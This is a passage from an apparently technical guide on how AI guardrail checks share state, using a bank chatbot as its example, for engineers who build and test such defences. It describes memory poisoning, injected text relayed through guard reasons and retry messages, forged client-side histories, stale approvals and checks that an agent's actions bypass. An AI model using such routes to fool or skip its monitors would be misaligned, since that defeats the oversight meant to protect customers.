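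| Stored verdicts | Any check, or a human approver | Enforcement code, later checks, software that recovers from a crash | A missed harm if an approval applies to changed text; a lockout if a block outlives its cause | Tie each verdict to the exact content, and let it expire |

People without write access can still influence most of these items. For example, a customer can't edit a classifier's score directly but can influence it through the words the classifier reads.

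A lockout is a false block that continues after the message that caused it. If the bank in the earlier example stored suspicion scores with the mother's account, anyone who asked the chatbot suspicious questions about her could lock her out. Letting the scores expire when the session ends avoids this.

### One false value, several failed checks

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes two relevant entries in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Memory and context poisoning means corrupting what an agent stores or retrieves, so that it behaves differently later. Cascading failures are errors that spread from one part of an automated system to others.

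Suppose the session record wrongly contains "identity verified". The check on tool calls then allows a refund to a new account, and the check on replies lets the chatbot reveal the balance. The software that counts disclosures skips this one because it treats the customer as the account holder. If the bank then saves the refund as an approved past case, the error can affect other customers' requests. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* attributes this kind of spread partly to stored state, which can cause a single bad step to keep repeating.

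A shared false value can outweigh the benefit of having several checks. If it makes all the checks fail together in a share s of attacks, and n checks otherwise each miss a share m independently, then

share of attacks that pass every check = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Four checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent. If a false value disables all four in 1% of attacks, they miss 1.01%, about 100 times as many. Adding a fifth check that relies on the same value would still leave about 1% of attacks undetected, so the bank would gain more by protecting the value than by adding the check.

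### Untrusted text in a reason or a memory

Suppose a customer uploads a letter to a bank, and a guardrail model explains its verdict by writing, "The letter says the bank has already approved this refund." A later model might treat the approval as fact. If the explanation quotes an instruction from the letter, the later model receives that instruction in a message from one of the bank's own guardrails and is more likely to follow it.

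Pydantic lets a guard write its reasoning into the message that asks the model to try again. A guard on tool results can check a failed tool's error message before the model reads it, but no guard checks a retry message that a tool guard wrote, because Pydantic treats it as the guard's own instruction. This is reasonable if the message is a fixed sentence the developer wrote, but if the guard copies part of a web page into it, that text reaches the model unchecked.

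Malicious text can do harm for longer if an agent saves it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When a developer opened a project, the assistant suggested installing missing packages. After the developer agreed, malicious content from the project reached the assistant's permanent memory and its system prompt. The content could then affect the assistant's work on other projects, even after a reboot.

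Cisco reported the flaw, and Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. This fix gives all stored memories less authority, so it doesn't require the software to recognise malicious text.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of authorised attacks against working agents. A single successful injection into memory was enough to affect later sessions. The testers also succeeded with what Microsoft calls session context contamination, in which data introduced early in a session biases later steps without triggering a control at any of them. (The context-poisoning category in Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik's framework covers the same problem in conversations.) Detecting this contamination requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Microsoft gives no success rates, so these findings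 show that the problem occurs in real products but not how often.

### History supplied by the customer's device

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the application sends it the earlier conversation each time. Some applications store that conversation on the user's device and accept it back with the next message. If the bank did this, someone could edit the stored copy to make it look as if the identity service had confirmed their identity. A check that relied on this history would then allow a payment it should have stopped.

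According to Pydantic's documentation, its software treats any message history an application passes in as the application's own. This includes the metadata, which is information attached to a message but not part of its text. A developer who receives history from an untrusted client should either load it through one of Pydantic's user-interface adapters, which never attach the client's metadata to message content, or use the sanitize_messages function, which resets the metadata on user prompts.

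Pydantic's input guard uses the metadata to distinguish a user's messages from those of other agents. When a run has no new prompt, the guard checks the latest user prompt in the history, skipping messages that the metadata identifies as another agent's. A client that controlled the metadata could therefore influence which message the guard checks.

Neither method, as Pydantic describes it, verifies that the conversation took place. The input guard also checks only one prompt, so a false statement elsewhere in the history can still reach the model. According to Pydantic's *Message history*, the software doesn't generate a new system prompt when it receives a non-empty history. If the bank keeps its rules in the system prompt, a history without that prompt could leave the model without the rules.

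*Trusted Message History*, from the documentation of another toolkit, Strands Agents, warns that a history can contain tool calls and tool results as well as text. In the Python version, if the history ends with a tool call, the toolkit runs it without calling the model. The documentation provides code that removes such calls, but warns that injected text and forged results elsewhere in the history would remain. It recommends building the history only from the application's own records.

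For the bank, this means keeping the conversation on its server and accepting only the new message from the customer's device. The bank then knows that each message really came from the customer, the chatbot or a tool. The customer can still lie, and a document that a tool retrieved can still contain instructions.

### Approvals that no longer match the text

A stored verdict saves computation when the same text comes up again, but the software has to recognize the text. It can do this with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Identical texts always produce the same string, and in practice different texts produce different strings.

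Suppose the bank stores each verdict together with the hash of the text that the check read:

1. A check reads "Please refund £40 to GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32" and allows it. The software stores "allow" under that text's hash.
2. A redactor replaces the account number with a placeholder.
3. Before the next step, the software calculates the hash of the redacted text. It finds no verdict under the new hash, so it runs the check again.

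If a redactor removes an account number from a message after a check has approved it, the approval no longer applies. The check may have allowed the message because the account belonged to the customer, and the redacted text no longer contains that evidence. The redacted message is probably harmless, but no check has judged it. Reusing a verdict is riskier when a check approves the redacted version and the software then sends the original to the payment system, because the payment includes an account number that the check never read.

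Pydantic's software follows a similar rule when another component sends the model a copy of the user's prompt. If the copy has the same text as the original in the history, the software applies the same redaction to both. If the text differs, the guard runs a second time, on the original. The documentation warns developers whose guards charge for each use about this extra call.

The hash must cover everything that affected the verdict. The reply "Yes, you can do that without telling her" has the same hash whether it answers the father with the surprise savings account or the son with his mother's password. A store that used only the reply's hash could return the father's "allow" in the son's conversation. The bank would also need to include the request, and probably the customer's identity status and the versions of the policy and the check. Each addition prevents some wrong matches but leaves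 the bank fewer verdicts to reuse.

A single extra space also produces a new hash. Usually the only effect is one unnecessary check. The bank could standardise spacing and capital letters before calculating the hash, but only if those differences can't change the verdict.

Human approvals can go stale too. *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of OWASP's standard for verifying the security of AI systems, requires an approval request to show the full details of the action, such as the recipient and the amount. Software must bind the approval to those details cryptographically. If an employee approves a £40 refund and the agent changes it to £400, the approval no longer matches. The bank should also let each approval work only once, so that a repeated call can't pay the £40 twice.

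Microsoft recommends generating the approval request from the tool call rather than from the agent's description of it. An employee who reads only "routine refund" might approve a payment to the wrong account, and the binding would then protect a decision based on false information.

Binding doesn't account for later policy changes. When a Pydantic run resumes after human approval, the guard runs again and can still block the call under a new policy. A verdict replayed after a crash, however, doesn't reflect rules the bank tightened during the outage.

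### Two requests or two customers with one record

Shared state can become wrong without any false input. Suppose the bank limits refunds to £100 a day, and a customer has already received £60. He asks for £40 on his phone and another £40 on his laptop at the same moment. Each check reads £60 from the record, calculates a total of £100 and allows the refund. Each then writes £100 to the record, although the customer has received £140.

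Databases can add each £40 to the current total instead of overwriting it, so the record would correctly contain £140. But the payments would still exceed the bank's limit, because both checks read the total before either payment changed it. To enforce the limit, the software has to check the total and reserve the £40 in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. The second request then finds £100 already reserved and fails. If a payment doesn't go through, the software has to release its reservation, or the customer loses £40 of his limit for the day.

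Suspicion scores have the same problem. If two checks both read a score of 0.3, and one adds 0.2 while the other adds 0.3, the final score should be 0.8. But if each check saves its own total, the record ends at 0.5 or 0.6, depending on which finishes last. If the record has a version number, the database can reject a write when the record has changed since the check read it. The check then reads the new value and tries again, which adds delay under heavy traffic.

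State can also leak between customers. If the bank stores session records by device identifier, for example, two people who share a tablet also share a record. The second person could inherit the first person's "identity verified" status, which would expose the first person's account, or their suspicion score, which would block an innocent customer.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing an agent's memory by session, user, organisation, agent or group, as the application requires. Amazon's software fills in the user's identifier when it looks up a record. Separate permission rules limit what each agent can reach, so they can still block a request for the wrong part of the memory. These controls wouldn't help with the shared tablet if the bank's software reported both people as the same user.

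Complete separation would also hide patterns the bank wants to find, such as questions about the mother spread over several chats. AWS accepts shared memory when a designer has planned it and specified which agents may use it. The bank could share a list of the kinds of facts it has disclosed about the mother, such as her branch and phone number, without sharing the conversations or the facts themselves.

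### Limiting what each component can write

Fixed fields can keep a customer's instructions out of the reason the first check records for its decision. The check writes one of eight codes, such as "possible impersonation", and the number of the message that caused it, rather than a sentence. A customer may be able to trick the check into choosing the wrong code, but he can't add his own text to the reason. If the later check needs more detail, it can read the original message, marked as the customer's words.

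AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends defining the type, maximum length and permitted values of each field, so that ordinary code can reject anything else. This works well for codes and scores, but less well for a field such as a customer's name, because any reasonable length limit leaves room for a short instruction. A field called "other comments" would again allow free text, which can carry instructions.

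AWS also warns against validating only what users type. Text can enter an agent's memory through tool results, messages from other agents and automated summaries of older records. AWS suggests checking content before storing it and again before summarising it. If both checks miss an attack, it goes into the summary.

Recording where each value came from lets later checks decide how far to rely on it. For example, a payment check could accept "identity verified" only if the identity service wrote it. If a customer says he has been verified, the software stores that as his claim. Microsoft similarly advises against granting an agent permissions based on the role it claims. The software must record the source itself, because a component that could label its own values could falsely name a trusted source.

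Summaries make this harder, because one sentence may combine a bank record with a customer's claim. The cautious rule is to trust a summary only as much as its least trusted source. But most conversations include something the customer wrote, so a check that needs a trusted fact could rarely use a summary and would usually have to go back to the original record.

The bank can also let only one component write to each field. Only the payment software would change the refund total, and the guardrails would read it. Pydantic applies this idea to tool calls by giving each guard its own read-only copy of the arguments. A guard can change the arguments only by returning a replacement. But a guard on a tool's result receives the tool's own object, so Pydantic has to ask developers not to alter it directly.

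Even if only one component can write to the shared state, it can still record something wrong, and the components that read it are likely to accept the error. Permissions also become outdated. AWS lists setting access rules once and never reviewing them as a common problem, because the rules gradually stop matching the system as it changes.

To detect changes made outside these rules, the bank can sign its records. AWS recommends an HMAC, a code that software calculates from the record and a secret key. The software stores the code with the record, calculates it again on reading, and treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering. A plain hash isn't enough, because anyone able to change a record could calculate a new hash for it. Amazon's memory service also keeps outdated records and marks them as invalid, which helps investigators reconstruct what happened. AWS notes that this history alone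 wouldn't reveal a change made outside the normal process.

But a valid signature shows only that someone with the key wrote the record. If a customer passes the identity check fraudulently, the identity service signs a false "identity verified" record. An old record also keeps its valid signature, so someone could reset the refund limit by restoring yesterday's total. The software can prevent this by checking a date or version number in the signed content.

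OWASP's Agent Memory Guard tool stores hashes of values that should never change, such as a user ID, and flags any alteration. That method doesn't suit a suspicion score, which should change with every turn.

### Expired and missing state

An expiry time limits how long a wrong value can do damage. The bank might accept an identity check for 15 minutes and a stored verdict until the end of the day. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends deleting stored material once nobody needs it, partly to prevent the reuse of tool results from earlier sessions.

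Expiry times are guesses about how long a value stays true. If a customer passes the identity check at 10:00 and reports his phone stolen at 10:05, the verification record stays wrong until it expires at 10:15. The bank should also cancel the verification as soon as it receives the report. A shorter expiry time would shorten the time the record is wrong, but customers would have to prove their identity more often. Such short expiry times don't suit the record of disclosed facts, which has to outlast the session.

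A check finds no stored value if the value has expired, the database is down or the session is new, and the software has to distinguish these cases. A new customer really has received £0 in refunds today. If the database doesn't respond, the total is unknown, but badly written code may treat it as £0 and allow a refund over the limit.

Pydantic documents that the run information passed to a guard omits earlier messages by design under Temporal, a system that lets long-running software resume after a crash. A guard that searches those messages for a warning sign would work in an ordinary run but have nothing to search under Temporal. If its code treats an empty history as a new conversation, it could allow a request that it would otherwise have stopped.

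Raising an error instead can leave the customer waiting indefinitely. Pydantic passes its own blocking errors on to the run, but an error type defined by the developer makes Temporal retry the guard, by default without limit, and the messages would still be missing each time.

Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* describes proposed requirements for systems that control agents' actions. They forbid any mode in which a failure lets an action skip the policy check, and require the system to record why it denies or defers an action. Deferring suits the bank's refunds. If the refund total is unavailable for 0.1% of 20,000 monthly requests, deferring makes 20 customers wait for an employee to check their payments, whereas allowing the requests would let 20 refunds bypass the daily limit.

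Strict handling of missing state also lets attackers cause delays. Anyone who could overload the database could hold up every refund, so the bank should apply the rule only to actions that need the missing value.

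## How to decide what to share and test the result

The bank has to test its own chain to decide what its checks should share. It should first test whether the checks receive the actions they are supposed to judge.

### Which actions the chain checks at all

Suppose the bank's chatbot can run small programs, and one of them contacts the payment system directly instead of making a tool call. The check on tool calls won't run, even if its record of past refunds is accurate.

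Toyoda and colleagues built *guardscope* to measure this kind of gap. The first stage examines a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 routes the control can check. The second stage runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. No language model takes part, so every run is the same. Before the run, the software sends an action that the control must refuse, because a control that hasn't finished starting up would look like one that misses everything. A separate sensor in the operating system's kernel records what happens, and guardscope compares that record with the control's own log. Each action gets one of three results:

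- Checked means that the control evaluated the action.
- Bypassed means that the action took effect without any evaluation.
- Prevented means that something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

The team tested eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel. A gateway combined with the agent program's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked in every run. The kernel control checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

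Adding another check in the same place therefore doesn't widen coverage. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as the agent program and the kernel. Their 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 routes come from analysis alone. "Checked" doesn't mean the control made the right decision.

The bank could run a simpler version by having a test agent make payments in every way it can, then comparing the payment system's records with the guardrail logs. Any payment missing from the guardrail logs bypassed the chain.

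### One check under five conditions

Next, the bank can test what context to share with a check that does receive the right actions. The bank needs a set of messages that people have labelled as fraud or harmless. It runs the same check on every message under five conditions that differ only in the shared context. In this example, the check is a language model and the context is an earlier classifier's verdict.

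| Condition | What the language model receives | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | The message alone | – | Nothing yet; this is the baseline |
| Irrelevant context | The message and a note of equal length, such as one about its language | No context | The effect of any added text |
| Correct context | The message and the true verdict | Irrelevant context | The most that a verdict could help |
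| False context | The message and the opposite verdict | Irrelevant context | The harm from a wrong verdict |
| Live context | The message and the classifier's real output | No context | The net effect in use |

The test includes an irrelevant note because any added text can change a verdict, as harmless Wikipedia passages did in experiments by She and colleagues. If accuracy falls by 3 points with the irrelevant note and by 10 with the false verdict, only about 7 points of the larger drop come from the verdict's content. Kapetanovic and colleagues write that their experiment lacked such a control, a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

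A language model that always copied the classifier would score 100% with correct context and 0% with false context, so the bank should never report the first score without the second.

Some verdicts change by chance, so the bank should run the no-context condition twice. If 2% of verdicts change between identical runs, a 3% flip rate with shared context is little evidence of an effect.

The test must also read verdicts the same way in every condition. Some test software takes whichever verdict has the higher probability as the judge's first token, instead of letting the judge write its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this shortcut on judges that compare two responses. It shifted the measured preference for the response shown first by 42 points, but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A bank that used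 the shortcut in only some conditions could mistake its effect for the effect of sharing.

### Why overall accuracy can hide harm

Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of messages and the language model alone is right about 80%, with independent errors. A false verdict overturns 40% of the language model's correct verdicts, and a correct one fixes 60% of its wrong verdicts. The language model is then right 92% of the time with correct context and 48% of the time with false context. With the classifier's real output, its accuracy is

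0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 48% = 89.8%

Sharing appears to have added nearly 10 points. But a fraudster who learns to fool the classifier makes the context false for all of his messages. If the same rates hold for fraud, the language model misses 52% of his attempts, compared with 20% when it works alone. Correct context is so common in the test that this loss barely affects the total.

The live condition's result can also differ from the 89.8% this calculation predicts. A much lower result would suggest that the classifier's real mistakes are more persuasive than the false verdicts the bank made up, or that they fall on harder messages.

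### What to record

For each condition, the bank should record:

- **The whole chain's precision and recall.** A later check can improve without changing what the chain blocks. The bank should calculate precision at the share of fraud in its real traffic.
- **Harmful and helpful flips, separately for fraud and harmless messages.** A harmful flip on a fraud is a missed attack, and one on a harmless message is a false alarm.
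- **Messages that both checks get wrong.** These show how much independent protection the second check adds.
- **Results under different orders.** Three checks can run in six orders, but the bank needs to test only the ones it might use, such as redaction before or after the fraud check.
- **Latency.** The slowest 5% of requests matter as well as the median, because those customers may give up.
- **Outcomes when state is missing.** The bank can disconnect the session record and count how many refunds the chain allows, blocks or defers. If none of 200 test refunds over the limit gets through, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

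### How many messages the test needs

A harmful flip can happen only on a message that the blind check judged correctly. To estimate the harmful flip rate, the number of such messages the bank needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected flip rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384. Only messages the blind check judged correctly count towards n, so if that check is 80% accurate, the bank needs about 480 labelled messages. If it wants the same margin for fraud and for harmless messages separately, it needs 384 correctly judged messages of each kind.

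Smaller tests leave wide margins of error. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured a harmful flip rate of 10.2% on 167 correct verdicts, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 15.1%. With their warning in the prompt, wrong labels caused no measured loss of accuracy on 219 messages, but the interval includes a loss of 5 points.

Measuring helpful flips takes more messages because the blind check makes few mistakes to correct. Estimating a 30% helpful flip rate to within 3 points takes about 900 wrong verdicts, which an 80% accurate check would produce from about 4,500 messages. Wrong live context is even rarer. If the classifier errs on 5% of messages, the bank would need about 7,700 correctly judged messages to find 384 with false context. In the false condition, every message comes with false context.

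Testing on live traffic can require less labelling. Counting flips needs no labels, as She and colleagues point out, and for a check with two possible verdicts, only flipped items change accuracy. The bank could run 10,000 messages with and without context and have people label only those whose verdicts differ, say 300. If 180 of those flips are harmful and 120 are helpful, sharing context lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The labellers shouldn't know which verdict came from which condition.

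### Recording a verdict before seeing another

If false context does a lot of harm, the bank can delay the earlier verdict instead of discarding it. In a blind-first design, the later check commits to its own verdict before it sees another:

1. The classifier judges the message, and the software stores its verdict where the language model can't read it.
2. The language model reads the message and any facts the policy requires, then records its verdict and reason.
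3. The software locks that record and shows the language model the classifier's verdict. The language model can add evidence it overlooked but can't erase its first answer.
4. If the two original verdicts differ, a fixed rule or a person decides.

Without the lock, the language model could still abandon a correct answer at this point, as models did after reading simulated peers' answers. If a fixed rule uses only the two original verdicts, the bank can skip the third step and save a model call.

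Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that an examiner notes the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print. The rules limit later changes to those notes, and the examiner documents each one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

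There is some evidence that reviewers reach different conclusions when they work blind. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing were about five times higher under a blind procedure. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. They also note that the study used real cases in which nobody knew the true answer. Blind reviewers may have caught more errors, but some of the extra disagreements could have been new mistakes.

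### A test on language models

The closest tests on language models show a judge a proposed answer rather than an earlier check's verdict. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that judges often accept a proposed answer that is plausible but wrong, and that they do so much less often if they commit to their own answer first.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested that remedy on short programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of solutions, and software kept the ones that scored best on a few visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the solutions were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 solutions in each run scored well but failed the hidden tests.

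| Task | Judge sees the solution at once (two runs) | Judge solves the task first (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's own solution was wrong, so comparing other solutions with it rewarded those that made the same mistake. Gozel therefore recommends first measuring how well the judge can do the task itself, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. For a guardrail, the no-context condition measures this.

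Opus solved the number-range task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect result may have depended partly on luck. The experiment was also small, and two other tasks showed no effect because Sonnet solved them easily. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the gap in current practice is easy to verify, as none of the 24 default judge configurations Gozel checked from widely used software packages made the judge commit to an answer first.

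### What blind-first costs and what it can't fix

Withholding information from people can be difficult. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking there. It is easier in software, where the developer controls what each check receives. Also, a language model that keeps nothing between calls can't infer from earlier messages that it receives only flagged ones.

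Disagreements between checks create the most work. In the bank's cascade with independent errors, check B cleared 4,946 of the requests that check A had flagged. If a person spent two minutes on each disagreement, reviewing them all would take about 165 hours. When the first check is deliberately oversensitive, the fixed rule should usually be to accept the later verdict. The bank could reserve human review for large payments.

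Earlier verdicts can bias the reviewer too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar when told that facial recognition software had given it a high score, although the scores were assigned at random. The bank could have reviewers judge the message before they see either verdict, and could mix in some unflagged messages so that reviewers don't assume every case is suspicious.

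Blind-first can't reveal a mistake that both checks make. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) estimates that an independent second examiner would disagree with the first in 81% of the cases where the first wrongly ruled out a match, and would repeat the mistake in the other 19%. The second examiner helps partly because some examiners make far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to do better. Two guardrails built on the same model lack that advantage. If their training left both unable to recognise a new kind of fraud, both will miss it, and no disagreement will alert the bank. The bank can reduce this risk by using different kinds of checks and by having people review some of the messages on which the checks agree.

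### Better, or only stricter

Shared context may make a check stricter without making it better at telling fraud from ordinary messages. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) argues that guardrails can't miss less harm without reducing usefulness, raising more false alarms or adding delay. It compares commercial services, small classifiers and prompted language models on attacks and harmless prompts.

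Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 1.000 on harmless prompts that look harmful, but only 0.010 on one set of attacks. A guard that flags almost nothing would produce that pattern. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are more informative because only the model's instructions changed.

| Instructions | F1 on a set of attacks | F1 on harmless prompts that look harmful | Average time on attacks |
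|---|---|---|---|
| Short policy | 0.778 | 0.963 | 0.42 seconds |
| Detailed policy | 0.862 | 0.957 | 0.59 seconds |
| Detailed policy and step-by-step reasoning | 0.895 | 0.821 | 1.86 seconds |

The trade-off is clear with step-by-step reasoning, which raised the false positive rate to about 30%, from about 7% with the short policy. This assumes the middle column's set contains only harmless prompts, as its description suggests. But the trade-off isn't always large, since the detailed policy caught many more attacks than the short one with very few extra false positives. The models are now old, and Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrails did well in the comparison.

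The bank can tell whether sharing makes a check more accurate or only stricter by comparing the check with and without the shared verdict at the same false positive rate. Suppose sharing a verdict raises recall from 85% to 90% and the false positive rate from 2% to 4%. The bank should make the blind check, which doesn't see the verdict, more sensitive until it also wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages. If the blind check's recall reaches 91%, sharing has made the check stricter but no more accurate.

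### Starting points for the bank

Before testing, the bank should decide how much gain it needs with live context and how much harm it will accept with false context. The table gives starting points, but the bank should follow its own results wherever they contradict a row.

| What to pass | To which checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | Checks on replies and tool calls | Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues measured higher precision on replies, though their design probably exaggerates the gain |
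| Retrieved documents | Only checks whose policy depends on them | She and colleagues measured mostly harmful flips on harmful requests, with 2025 guards |
| Redacted text | Outside services, and checks that don't need the removed details | Software documentation describes the behaviour; the effect on later verdicts is unmeasured |
| Scores | Routing rules and code that combines scores, but not a language model's prompt | Cunningham and colleagues measured large savings in compute; Kapetanovic and colleagues measured shifted judgments when prompts contained scores |
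| Verdicts | Enforcement code, or a later check that has already recorded its own verdict | Brown and colleagues measured many harmful flips; the evidence for blind-first is indirect |
| Reasons | Language models, as a fixed code for a fact to verify | Some notes led judges to useful evidence in tests by Brown and colleagues, but nobody has tested codes |
| Verified facts, such as refunds already paid | Checks on tool calls and replies | Cong and colleagues measured a large gain on cases designed to require such facts |
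| A running suspicion score | Routing rules and mild responses, such as an extra identity check | Weak; the detector by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik often failed on new types of attack |
| Past cases | Checks on borderline requests, after someone has verified each outcome | Yao and colleagues measured large shifts from both correct and wrong outcomes |
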